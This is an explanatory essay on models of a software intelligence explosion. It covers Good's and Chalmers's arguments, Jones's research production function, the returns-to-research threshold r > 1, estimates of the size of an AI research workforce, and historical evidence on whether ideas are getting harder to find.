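# Intelligence explosion models and the assumption that AI research output scales with AI labour

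## The feedback loop and the terms needed to describe it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical episode in which AI systems do AI research that produces better AI systems, and progress speeds up sharply as a result. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes advances that would normally take years arriving within months or less. The loop could include hardware, since AI can help to design chips, but new chips need factories that take years to build, whereas a company can start using a better algorithm almost immediately. Much of the recent literature therefore assumes a fixed stock of chips and examines what better software could do on its own. An intelligence explosion under that assumption is called a software intelligence explosion.

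Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. The case for one rests on an argument from the 1960s, on equations that later writers borrowed from economics to make the argument precise, and on measurements of the quantities that the equations do not specify.

### Good's argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His reasoning runs like this:

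1. Suppose somebody builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses every human being in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. That machine can do the same, and so can its successor.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

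Good left the repetition implicit, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explains why the machine can design one better than itself. People built the machine, so it is at most as good as the best machine that people can design. It is also a better designer than any person, so it can design a machine that exceeds that limit.

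The explosion does not follow from this. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the total gain after fifty generations is about 117-fold. But if each gain makes possible only half as large a percentage gain in the next generation, as Chalmers supposes in an example that starts at 10 per cent, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good required. Good's argument therefore also needs the unstated premise that a better designer produces improvements at least as large, in proportion, as the last ones. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

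He supports the premise only briefly, writing that small differences in design ability among people seem to make large differences in what they design. His example contrasts Alan Turing, who designed the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad finds this weak. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his critique cites transistor counts, which rose from 3,500 in the best circuits of 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, without computers becoming anything like 33 million times more intelligent. Neither piece of evidence tests the premise directly. Turing is one man in a field that was then nearly empty, and the transistor count concerns how hardware affects intelligence, whereas the premise concerns how intelligence affects the design of its successor.

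Chalmers also concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, perhaps its logarithm, on which it fails. This is a good reason to start from things that can be counted.

### What goes into AI research

A researcher might suspect that a different mix of training data would give a better model. To test the idea, someone has to write the code, train a few small models with and without the change, read the results, and judge whether the gain will hold at full size. If the change looks good, it goes into the training run for the next large model. Besides algorithms, Chan and colleagues count better code, synthetic data, training environments, research management and wholly new paradigms as software progress.

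Having ideas and writing code is labour, and AI systems can supply some of it. The rest of the process needs compute, which has three uses here:

- Inference compute runs the AI systems that do the research.
- Experimental compute tests their ideas, mostly by training models that nobody will release.
- Training compute produces the final model.

These uses draw on the same chips, so a laboratory that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips left to test their ideas. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. They found no data on the share of spending that goes to running AI researchers.

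### Efficiency, capability and elasticity

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If training a model took 1,000 chips for a month last year and training an equally good one takes 500 chips for a month today, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. A therefore doubled between nine and ten times, or about once every nine months.

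This definition concerns training, but the feedback loop also requires that models take less compute to run. If a stock of chips runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher and the compute needed for each copy halves, the same chips can run 20,000. Ord writes the quantity of AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency, so better algorithms increase the amount of labour. Using one A for both training and running is a simplification. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level while needing about as much compute to run as today's systems.

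Capability, unlike efficiency, is the set of tasks a system can do at all. A system that solves 40 out of 100 research problems still solves 40 if it later needs only half the compute to run. If its successor solves 60, capability has risen. A laboratory can convert efficiency into capability by using the compute it saves for a stronger model, but it has to choose to do so.

Efficiency has a natural unit, the compute needed for a given result, but capability has none. Ord gives the example of a chess program that gains 100 Elo points a year. Its rating grows linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78 per cent a year. Both descriptions are correct. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, can likewise be used directly or exponentiated, and Cunningham and colleagues use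 its exponential.

Researchers therefore tend to model A, but Ord observes that such a model, strictly speaking, describes an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, in which the number of researchers grows while their ability stays the same. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on their own intelligence. The loop requires improvement only in the capabilities that help AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues allow for a narrow acceleration, in which systems improve rapidly at optimising algorithms but much less at the work that the wider economy pays for.

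The last of these terms is elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If having 1 per cent more researchers speeds up discovery by 0.6 per cent, the elasticity is 0.6. Doubling the number of researchers then makes discovery only about 1.5 times as fast.

Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1 per cent more efficiency gives 1 per cent more AI labour, and 1 per cent more AI labour gives 0.5 per cent more discoveries, then 1 per cent more efficiency gives 0.5 per cent more discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues build their whole analysis on the rule that the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it. An elasticity close to zero at any link therefore disables the loop, however strong the other links are.

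### Growth and doubling times

The easiest way to tell kinds of growth apart is to look at how long each successive doubling takes.

| Growth | Time for successive doublings |
| --- | --- |
| Linear: start at 100, add 100 a year | 1, 2, 4, 8 years |
| Exponential: double every two years | 2, 2, 2, 2 years |
| Faster than exponential: each doubling takes half as long as the last | 2, 1, ½, ¼ years |
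| Faster than exponential: monthly growth rate climbs from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on | 3.7, 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 months |

Ord takes the halving sequence from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1985. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research and that AI systems do the research. Each doubling makes the AI systems work twice as fast, so the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point the model has gone through infinitely many doublings. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and he treats the date as a sign that something outside the model must become the dominant influence before then.

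Growth can speed up without any such date. In another of Ord's examples, the monthly growth rate rises by ten percentage points each month. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, but the times shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit. Shrinking doubling times are therefore evidence that growth is accelerating, but not that such a date exists.

Progress can continue even as doubling times lengthen. When economists write that growth "fizzles out", they usually mean that the percentage rate falls, which happens even when growth is linear.

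### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Public discussion mostly uses another phrase, "recursive self-improvement", which has at least three meanings. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, sorted these meanings in a short research note. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, use the phrase for any feedback from AI systems into AI development. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for full automation, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

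Other recent works divide along similar lines. Ord deliberately uses the inclusive sense, which covers cases where people still do nearly all the work or where the gains soon run out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise starts from AI that helps with its own research, and says an explosion could follow, particularly if the systems become fully autonomous. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, goes further and includes bounded self-refinement, such as a model that trains on its own worked answers. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) quotes Clark, who distinguishes two definitions: a "maximalist" one, in which AI autonomously designs its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity speeds up at a compounding rate.

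Someone who asks whether recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore be told yes, because feedback has existed for as long as computers have helped to design computers, or no, because, as Favaro and Clark write, full automation has not arrived. They can also be asked for data on how strong the feedback is. "Intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of progress compressed into months, which a single large jump in research speed could cause, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

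They base their analysis on a simpler notion, self-sustaining acceleration, which is the right one for testing Good's premise. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate keeps rising even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, do not increase. This condition matters because AI laboratories have been adding staff and chips rapidly. Faster progress in a year when both tripled is weak evidence about the loop. The test is whether progress would keep accelerating if hiring and chip purchases stopped.

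### Automation without acceleration, and the reverse

Fully automating research does not by itself guarantee an explosion, though Good inferred one directly from a machine that can do the research, and Cunningham and colleagues complain that people still make this inference. Suppose AI systems take over every research task on a fixed stock of chips, and their first doubling of efficiency takes one month. This doubles the workforce. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, because the easy ideas have gone, the second takes a month and a half and the third takes two and a quarter months. Efficiency therefore grows at a falling rate even though research is fully automated. Progress may still be far quicker than it was under human researchers, because switching to a larger workforce raises the pace, but that increase happens only once.

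If each doubling needs only one and a half times the work of the last, the doubling times shrink instead, from one month to about three weeks to a little over two weeks. The two cases have the same degree of automation and differ only in how fast ideas get harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this as a stability threshold. Runaway growth begins when a gain in AI research ability adds more to future research than rising difficulty takes away, and this threshold does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

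Acceleration can also come before full automation. Suppose that a fixed number of people still do some of the tasks, so that 1 per cent more AI labour adds only 0.8 per cent to total research effort. Doubling the AI workforce then multiplies effort by about 1.74. If the next doubling of efficiency needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, it still takes less time. But the 0.8 figure may fall as AI labour becomes abundant, because the tasks left to people can limit overall progress. The acceleration would then end, making it what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

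Ajeya Cotra, whom Cunningham quotes, distinguishes three milestones in automation. At "adequacy", a field could still function without people, but only barely. At "parity", it would lose more by giving up its AI systems than by giving up its people. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise output. A laboratory's growth rate could still fall after it passed all three. The ability to automate work also does not guarantee that anyone will do so, since regulation or slow adoption can keep people in their jobs.

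### What a software intelligence explosion has to assume

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that work against the loop: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time. Reversing each friction gives an assumption, and a software intelligence explosion requires all of these assumptions to hold.

1. Ideas get harder to find slowly enough. Each doubling of efficiency has to add so much research effort that the next doubling comes sooner.
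2. More copies can do the work of better researchers. Efficiency alone buys a larger number of equally able AI systems, and some problems may yield only to an abler one.
3. Extra AI labour can make up for experimental compute, which by assumption does not grow.
4. Better algorithms do not depend on ever larger training runs or on fresh data, although laboratories found most of the existing ones while both were growing.
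5. A vast number of copies can work side by side without repeating one another, and each round of improvement gets shorter. A large training run can now take three months or more.
6. AI systems really do supply enough of the research labour, including the parts that are hard to automate.
7. The acceleration lasts. Algorithms presumably have some limit, and if it lies close by, the loop could meet every other requirement and still produce only a modest burst of progress.

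## How a research production function yields an explosion condition

A software intelligence explosion can happen only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. To calculate this limit, researchers use a research production function, a formula that gives the rate of technical progress from research inputs and the current level of technology. Most of them borrow it from the economist Charles Jones. In the growth models of the early 1990s, more researchers meant permanently faster growth. Jones argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this, and he proposed a modified model.

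### Jones's equation

In the notation of Ord and of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For Jones it is an economy's stock of ideas, and in the AI models it is algorithmic efficiency.
- dA/dt is the rate of change of A, the amount that research adds to it per month or year.
- L is the number of researchers.
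- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive research is overall.
- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, is the elasticity of progress to research effort at a given moment. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes.
- β (beta), which is above zero, measures how strongly the proportional rate of progress falls as technology advances.

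The exponent 1−β reflects the net result of two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries make today's researchers more effective, which Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls "standing on shoulders". But each new discovery may also be harder to make, which he compares to catching fish in a pond stocked with only 100. If β = 0.5 and A rises fourfold, each researcher adds twice as much to A per month as before, so the first effect outweighs the second in absolute terms. But because A is now four times as large, the proportional increase is only half what it was. If β is above 1, even the absolute increase falls as A rises.

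### Why a fixed number of researchers slows down

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, g:

g = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If L stays the same, every rise in A lowers g, so each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 0.5, that factor is about 1.4. A team that doubles efficiency in its first year would need 1.4 years for the second doubling, two years for the third and 32 years for the eleventh.

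The growth rate holds steady only if L grows fast enough for L^λ to offset A^β. That happens when:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 0.8 and the number of researchers grows by 5 per cent a year, A grows by 4 per cent a year on a balanced growth path, where inputs and technology both grow at constant rates. The number of researchers can keep growing only if the population does, so Jones concluded in 1995 that long-run economic growth depends on population growth. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives the same result in a more general form, with long-run growth equal to the growth rate of research effort multiplied by the degree of increasing returns.

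### Replacing researchers with compute

So far, better technology does not increase the number of researchers. Now suppose AI systems do all the research, using a fixed amount of compute C. Their labour then equals compute times efficiency, or L = CA.

A multiplies the whole of C because ideas are what economists call nonrival. Jones gives the example of a chip design, which ten factories can use as easily as one. A laboratory can likewise run a better algorithm on every chip it has.

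Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and the proportional growth rate becomes:

g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, A^(λ−β) is the only part that changes. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. If the two are equal, g is constant and A grows exponentially. So growth accelerates exactly when λ exceeds β, which is the same as r exceeding one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same threshold, and adds that above it A reaches infinity in finite time. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which exceeds one under the same condition.)

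For each doubling of A to take no longer than the last, the research workforce has to grow by a factor of at least 2^(1/r) per doubling. That factor is 1.78 when r = 1.2 and 2.38 when r = 0.8. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, so successive doublings get faster when r = 1.2 and slower when r = 0.8.

The same equation gives the definition of r as the number of doublings of A per doubling of cumulative research effort. Tadepalli integrates it and finds that A^β rises in line with all the research done so far, discounted for duplicated work. When this cumulative research increases by 1 per cent, the growth rate changes by r−1 per cent, so it rises by 0.2 per cent if r is 1.2 and falls by 0.2 per cent if r is 0.8.

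The substitution is older than the economic models of AI. Ord credits it to Solomonoff in 1985 and to Hans Moravec, a roboticist, in 1999 and 2003. Both applied it to hardware, with AI labour speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. The equation gives Solomonoff's sequence of two years, one year, six months and so on when λ = 1 and β = 0, so that ideas never get harder to find and r is infinite. Jones's equation added the possibility that the feedback loop fades.

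Economists have made a parallel argument about the whole economy. They call models like Jones's *semi-endogenous* because research drives growth but the long-run rate depends on outside inputs such as population. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), these models generally produce explosive growth once an economy can add labour by reinvesting its output, for example by building more AI systems. This condition is easier to meet than the one for software alone, since the economy can also build more chips. Epoch AI considers the software-only requirements "considerably stronger" than those for software and hardware together.

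### Doubling times on either side of the threshold

With L = CA, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. In the table, λ is 0.6 and β varies. Times are expressed as multiples of the first doubling time.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second doubling | 0.93 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Sixth doubling | 0.71 | 1 | 1.68 |
| Eleventh doubling | 0.50 | 1 | 2.83 |
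| First ten doublings together | 7.5 | 10 | 16.7 |
| All doublings together | 14.9 | no limit | no limit |

Ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold. By then, the doubling time has halved if r is 1.2 and is about 2.8 times as long if r is 0.8. If the first doubling takes six months, the thousandfold gain takes a little under four years with r = 1.2 and a little over eight with r = 0.8. With r = 1.2, the equation also has a finite-time singularity about seven and a half years after the start, roughly 15 times the first doubling time.

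The two cases would be hard to tell apart at first. The second doubling would take 5.6 months with r = 1.2 and 6.7 months with r = 0.8, and nobody measures algorithmic efficiency that precisely.

When r is slightly above one, progress also accelerates only gently. In the r = 1.2 case, A must rise ten-billion-fold before progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and algorithms may reach their limit long before that.

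Whether growth speeds up depends only on r, but how sharply it speeds up also depends on λ. If r stays at 1.2 and λ rises to 1, the doubling time halves after six doublings instead of ten, and all the doublings together take about nine times as long as the first. If λ falls to 0.3, the halving takes twenty doublings, and all the doublings together take about 29 times as long as the first. Two forecasters who agree on r can therefore differ by a factor of three on the time left until the singularity.

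Below the threshold, progress can still be fast. With r = 0.8, A eventually rises about a hundredfold each time the elapsed time doubles. With a fixed human staff and the same β, it would rise about 2.5-fold. The stock of chips is also unlikely to stay fixed in practice. If C grows at a steady rate, the r = 0.8 case settles into exponential growth in which efficiency doubles four times for every doubling of compute. The growth rate no longer falls, but it depends on compute growth from outside the feedback loop, so the acceleration is not self-sustaining.

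### How large the AI workforce would be

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI research in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They start at the point where AI systems can do every task in AI software research, and first argue that there would be very many of these systems.

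Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a frontier model owns enough chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated the number in 2025 at probably hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. They expected growth because of a 2022 finding about how to use training compute efficiently. When training compute grows a hundredfold, the model should become about ten times as large, and so each copy should need about ten times as much compute to run. The chips used for training can then run about ten times as many copies.

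They guess, partly from conference attendance, that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some kind of AI software research, most of them not on state-of-the-art systems. Chan and colleagues put the number at frontier companies in the thousands.

The comparison depends on how much work each copy does. Eth and Davidson concede that the first systems able to do the whole job might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. They reply that this gap would shrink quickly, since they estimate efficiency already doubles about every six months. But closing a thousandfold gap takes ten doublings, or about five years at that pace. Their reply therefore works only if AI systems speed up research considerably before they can replace the human researchers.

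### The jump at automation and the acceleration after it

The equation also gives the one-off jump in speed when a larger AI workforce takes over from people. If the workforce becomes M times as large, progress becomes M^λ times as fast. With λ = 0.6, workforces 10, 100 and 1,000 times as large make progress about 4, 16 and 63 times as fast. The jump does not depend on β. Growth then speeds up if r is above one and slows down if r is below one, whatever the size of the workforce.

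Eth and Davidson guess that the jump would cut the time for efficiency to double from six months to a month or two, making progress three to six times as fast. With λ = 0.6, a workforce six to twenty times as large would produce that speed-up. They expect a workforce orders of magnitude larger, so their guess is well below the speed-up the equation would give.

They work through two cases for the period after the jump, both starting with a doubling time of one month and ignoring duplicated work (λ = 1). With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software still becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. Their very rough estimate for current progress is 64-fold a year, but that includes the gains from more and better chips. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so the next four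 take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. An infinite series of these doublings would take less than three months in total.

A large jump can produce something like an explosion even when r is below one. Eth and Davidson give a case where r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. The first year then brings about 30 doublings, with the first six taking only about three weeks. Those 30 doublings equal five years of progress at their estimate of today's rate. The second year brings one and a half years' worth of progress at that rate, and the third about one. The first year would count as an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define the term, although the growth rate would be falling throughout.

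### What the substitution takes for granted

The equation L = CA treats the work of all copies as a single sum. Tadepalli points out that Jones's equation does not distinguish between types of researcher, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Eth and Davidson begin with a toy model in which every AI system is equally productive and research only reduces the compute needed to run them. They then widen the definition of A, so that a gain in capability counts as a doubling of A if it raises research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. This lets the equation cover more capable systems, but the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability no longer measures A.

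Even in the narrow sense, L depends on how efficiently models run, whereas most of the data concern how efficiently they train. Eth and Davidson mention that if researchers get the same performance from a model half the size, running it takes half the compute but training it takes only a quarter, because a smaller model also needs less data. If all progress were of this kind, running efficiency would grow only as the square root of training efficiency. With A measured by training efficiency, progress would then accelerate only if r were above two, and it would slow down in the table's r = 1.2 case. Eth and Davidson expect the two efficiencies to improve at roughly similar rates, because some other techniques reduce only the compute needed to run a model.

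These equations use compute only to run AI researchers and assume that experiments need none. Epoch AI warns that experiments probably matter a great deal and that better software may not much reduce the compute they need, in which case the model overstates the case for an explosion. Tadepalli likewise uses "compute" to mean only inference compute, and says that the resulting conditions do not cover a shortage of compute for training or experiments.

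In the equations, work can also be divided among any number of AI researchers. Going from ten million researchers to twenty million speeds up progress by the same factor as going from ten to twenty. Every improvement immediately enlarges the workforce, with no delay for a training run.

Finally, the formula holds λ and β constant however far A rises, so it can be extrapolated over ten or more doublings. Eth and Davidson justify this theoretically by suggesting that a field may contain many independent problems whose difficulty varies over orders of magnitude. Each doubling of cumulative effort then solves about the same number of new problems. If every solution improves software by a similar percentage, each doubling of cumulative effort produces the same number of doublings of A. They also point to experience curves, in which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling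 of cumulative production. Those curves describe manufacturing more than research, and Eth and Davidson list this formula among the places where a mistake could overturn their analysis. They accept that r must eventually fall, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different algorithms. The link between acceleration and a singularity also depends on the formula, and that link does not hold in some of Ord's other equations.

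## Diminishing returns in the history of research

Jones's equation does not specify the sizes of λ and β. Researchers can estimate them from fields that have decades of records on research spending and results. The best-known attempt is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), co-written by the same Charles Jones.

### Growth per researcher

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers raise crop yields by 2 per cent a year, and a generation later it takes 4,000 researchers to achieve the same growth rate, research productivity has fallen by three quarters.

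"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. The result, called the effective number of researchers, is the number of people the budget could have hired, so money spent on equipment also counts as researchers.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew roughly 35 per cent a year. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 18.

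For crops, the output is yield per acre. Research on corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while the productivity of that research fell 52-fold, according to the article's results as tabulated in Bui's (2025) lecture slides. If research on crop protection, such as pesticides, also counts as an input, the fall for corn is 12-fold. For cotton, including crop protection turns a fall in research productivity into a rise, an exception to the article's claim that ideas are getting harder to find in every area it examines.

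For diseases, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares years of life saved with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. Productivity in breast cancer research fell 8-fold measured against publications and 23-fold measured against trials. For all cancers together, it rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. In the drug industry, research effort rose ninefold after 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. Research productivity in the industry had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but then partly recovered, so the overall fall by 2014 was fivefold.

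Companies show the same pattern. Among 469 listed firms with three decades of data, research effort nearly quadrupled and sales growth per researcher fell ninefold. For the whole American economy, the measure of research output is total factor productivity, the part of production that more labour and capital do not explain. Research productivity by this measure fell by 5.1 per cent a year between 1930 and 2015, halving about every 14 years.

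### From falling productivity to r

Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth of the output. For chips this is 6.8 per cent divided by 35 per cent, or about 0.2. For the whole economy it is 5.1 per cent divided by about 1.6 per cent, or 3.1. If λ is 1, r equals 1/β, which is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy.

*Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) also recalculates β. The average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to college. If so, the wage series understates how fast the price of a given level of talent rose. The appendix therefore adds one percentage point a year to wage growth, which makes each annual fall one point smaller. The table uses these adjusted figures, which are slightly more favourable to acceleration than the originals.

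| Case | Annual fall in research productivity | β | r (λ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, transistor density | 5.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Chips, industry productivity | 4.6% | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Listed firms, market value | 8.2% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Listed firms, sales | 10.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| US agriculture, US research | 2.7% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Listed firms, employment | 13.5% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Whole US economy | 4.1% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
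| US agriculture, global research | 4.5% | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 6.3% | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research | 8.9% | 6.4 | 0.16 |

The highest r is about thirty times the lowest, and the threshold of one falls in the middle of the range. Diseases and new drugs are missing because the method cannot estimate β when output is a number of years or approvals instead of a growth rate.

Setting λ to 1 does little harm here because, when output grows at a steady rate, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.6, β would be 0.6 times the figure in the table, and r would stay the same.

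All of the paper's β values are above zero except the one for cotton with crop protection included, so in that sense ideas do get harder to find. But a positive β guarantees a slowdown only when the number of researchers is fixed. In the software loop, that number rises with efficiency, so growth still speeds up if λ exceeds β.

Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold over the 43 years, while transistor density doubled about 21 times. The research effort needed doubled only a little over four times, so each doubling of density took about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated despite the fall in research productivity. In the whole economy, by contrast, each doubling of productivity takes nearly six times as many researchers as the last (2^2.5), and each doubling of corn yields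 takes more than 80 times as many.

The annual fall in research productivity is a poor guide to r, which depends on how much harder research gets with each doubling of output. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, but chips were also improving about twenty times as fast.

### Transistors, performance or economic value

The first two rows of the table describe much the same research, but r is 5 in the first and 3.3 in the second. The first is based on transistor counts and the second on the total factor productivity of the semiconductor industry, which is closer to economic value.

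Using a measure of performance can change the result much more. Thorstad, the critic of Chalmers's argument, cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Suppose a program starts with a rating of 1,000 and gains 50 points each time transistor density doubles. Over the 21 doublings, its rating rises to 2,050, which is roughly one doubling. The research effort behind the chips doubled four times, so for the same research and the same chips, r is about a quarter when output is measured in rating points instead of transistor density.

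The value of r depends on how output is measured, and not only for chips. Measuring chip output as the square root of transistor density instead of density itself halves r, and using the square doubles it. A commentator on an early version of the article in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* similarly asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark for whether ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues themselves don't use this benchmark for drugs. They count approvals per year, because a constant number of new drugs each year would be a falling percentage of all existing drugs and would make the decline look steeper.

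An explosion condition based on r is not arbitrary, even though r depends on the unit used to measure output, because the feedback loop has a second link that depends on the same unit. The strength of the loop is r multiplied by the percentage increase in research labour that comes from a 1 per cent increase in output. Suppose efficiency A has an r of 1.2, and AI labour rises in proportion to A. If output is measured as the square root of A instead, r drops to 0.6, but each doubling of output is now a fourfold rise in A and in AI labour. The strength of the loop is 1.2 × 1 with the first unit and 0.6 × 2 with the second, which is 1.2 in both cases.

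The threshold of r = 1 therefore applies only when doubling output doubles the research workforce. Algorithmic efficiency meets this condition, at least if it measures the compute needed to run AI researchers. Doubling transistor density, corn yields or national productivity doesn't double the number of chip designers, agronomists or inventors, so the historical values of r are evidence about how quickly research problems get harder, but only weak evidence about whether a software loop would accelerate.

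### How many researchers, and how good?

The researcher count in the chip case depends on which companies are included and how much of each company's budget went to semiconductors, so Bloom and colleagues try several versions. Productivity falls 8-fold when they weight every firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 347-fold when they count only Intel. With density growing at 35 per cent a year, r is about 7 in the first version and 2.6 in the second, which puts it above one in both.

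For the economy as a whole the choice matters less. The count from spending and wages closely follows a direct count of full-time researchers in the United States, and adding researchers in other rich countries, China and Russia leaves the decline in research productivity about as large or makes it larger. The authors also argue that errors in measuring output can't account for the decline. Their research inputs grow by at least 5 to 7 per cent a year, and so double every 10 to 15 years. For research productivity to stay constant, the true growth rate would have had to double just as often, and an error that large would be hard to miss.

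Average output per researcher may also have fallen because the mix of researchers has changed. If the most gifted people go into research first, a field that hires ten times as many will have to accept less gifted ones, and average output will fall even if the problems are no harder. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) showing that such a decline occurs as more people choose research over production, and that it is temporary.

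This matters for AI because copies of one model are all equally able. Whatever part of β comes from lower average ability should be absent when the extra researchers are copies. The wage adjustment in the table gives an idea of the size of this effect. It is equivalent to assuming that average ability fell by 1 per cent a year, and it raises r for the economy from about 0.3 to 0.4. For r to reach one, average ability would have had to fall by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1930 to 2015, which would leave the average researcher of 2015 with roughly one-twentieth of the ability of the average researcher of 1930. Selection can therefore explain some of the decline, but surely not most of it.

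Another human limitation is the time it takes to learn a field. Benjamin Jones (2009) found that as knowledge accumulates, inventors are older when they make their first invention and work in larger teams. AI systems can absorb a large literature much faster than people, and even Thorstad accepts that this would give them an advantage. Nobody has separated these human causes of diminishing returns from the difficulty of the problems well enough to estimate β for AI researchers.

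### Are patents getting harder to find?

Fort and colleagues also challenge the finding, in work first circulated in 2025. They object that Bloom and colleagues observe research spending and growth but not ideas. Bloom and colleagues assume that ideas and growth rise one for one, and so attribute the gap between spending and growth to ideas becoming harder to find. But new regulation or weaker competition could also hold growth down, even if researchers are as inventive as ever.

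To separate the two steps, Fort and colleagues matched patents to census records for all American private-sector firms with employees, from 1977 to 2021. They first looked at whether research spending still produces patents. Patents per dollar of research fell among listed companies, as earlier studies had found, but rose among all firms. The share of patents belonging to listed companies fell from 63 to 55 per cent, and manufacturers' share of "breakthrough" patents fell from 73 to 12 per cent, so studies confined to either group miss a growing part of American invention.

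They then followed individual firms over time. When a firm increased its research spending by 1 per cent, its patents rose by 0.26 per cent in the late 1970s and by 0.48 per cent in the 2010s. They acknowledge that these are correlations, but the change is the opposite of what one would expect if ideas were running out. The link between a firm's patents and the growth of its sales per worker did not weaken over the period either. However, the growth that firms achieved for reasons other than their own patents declined.

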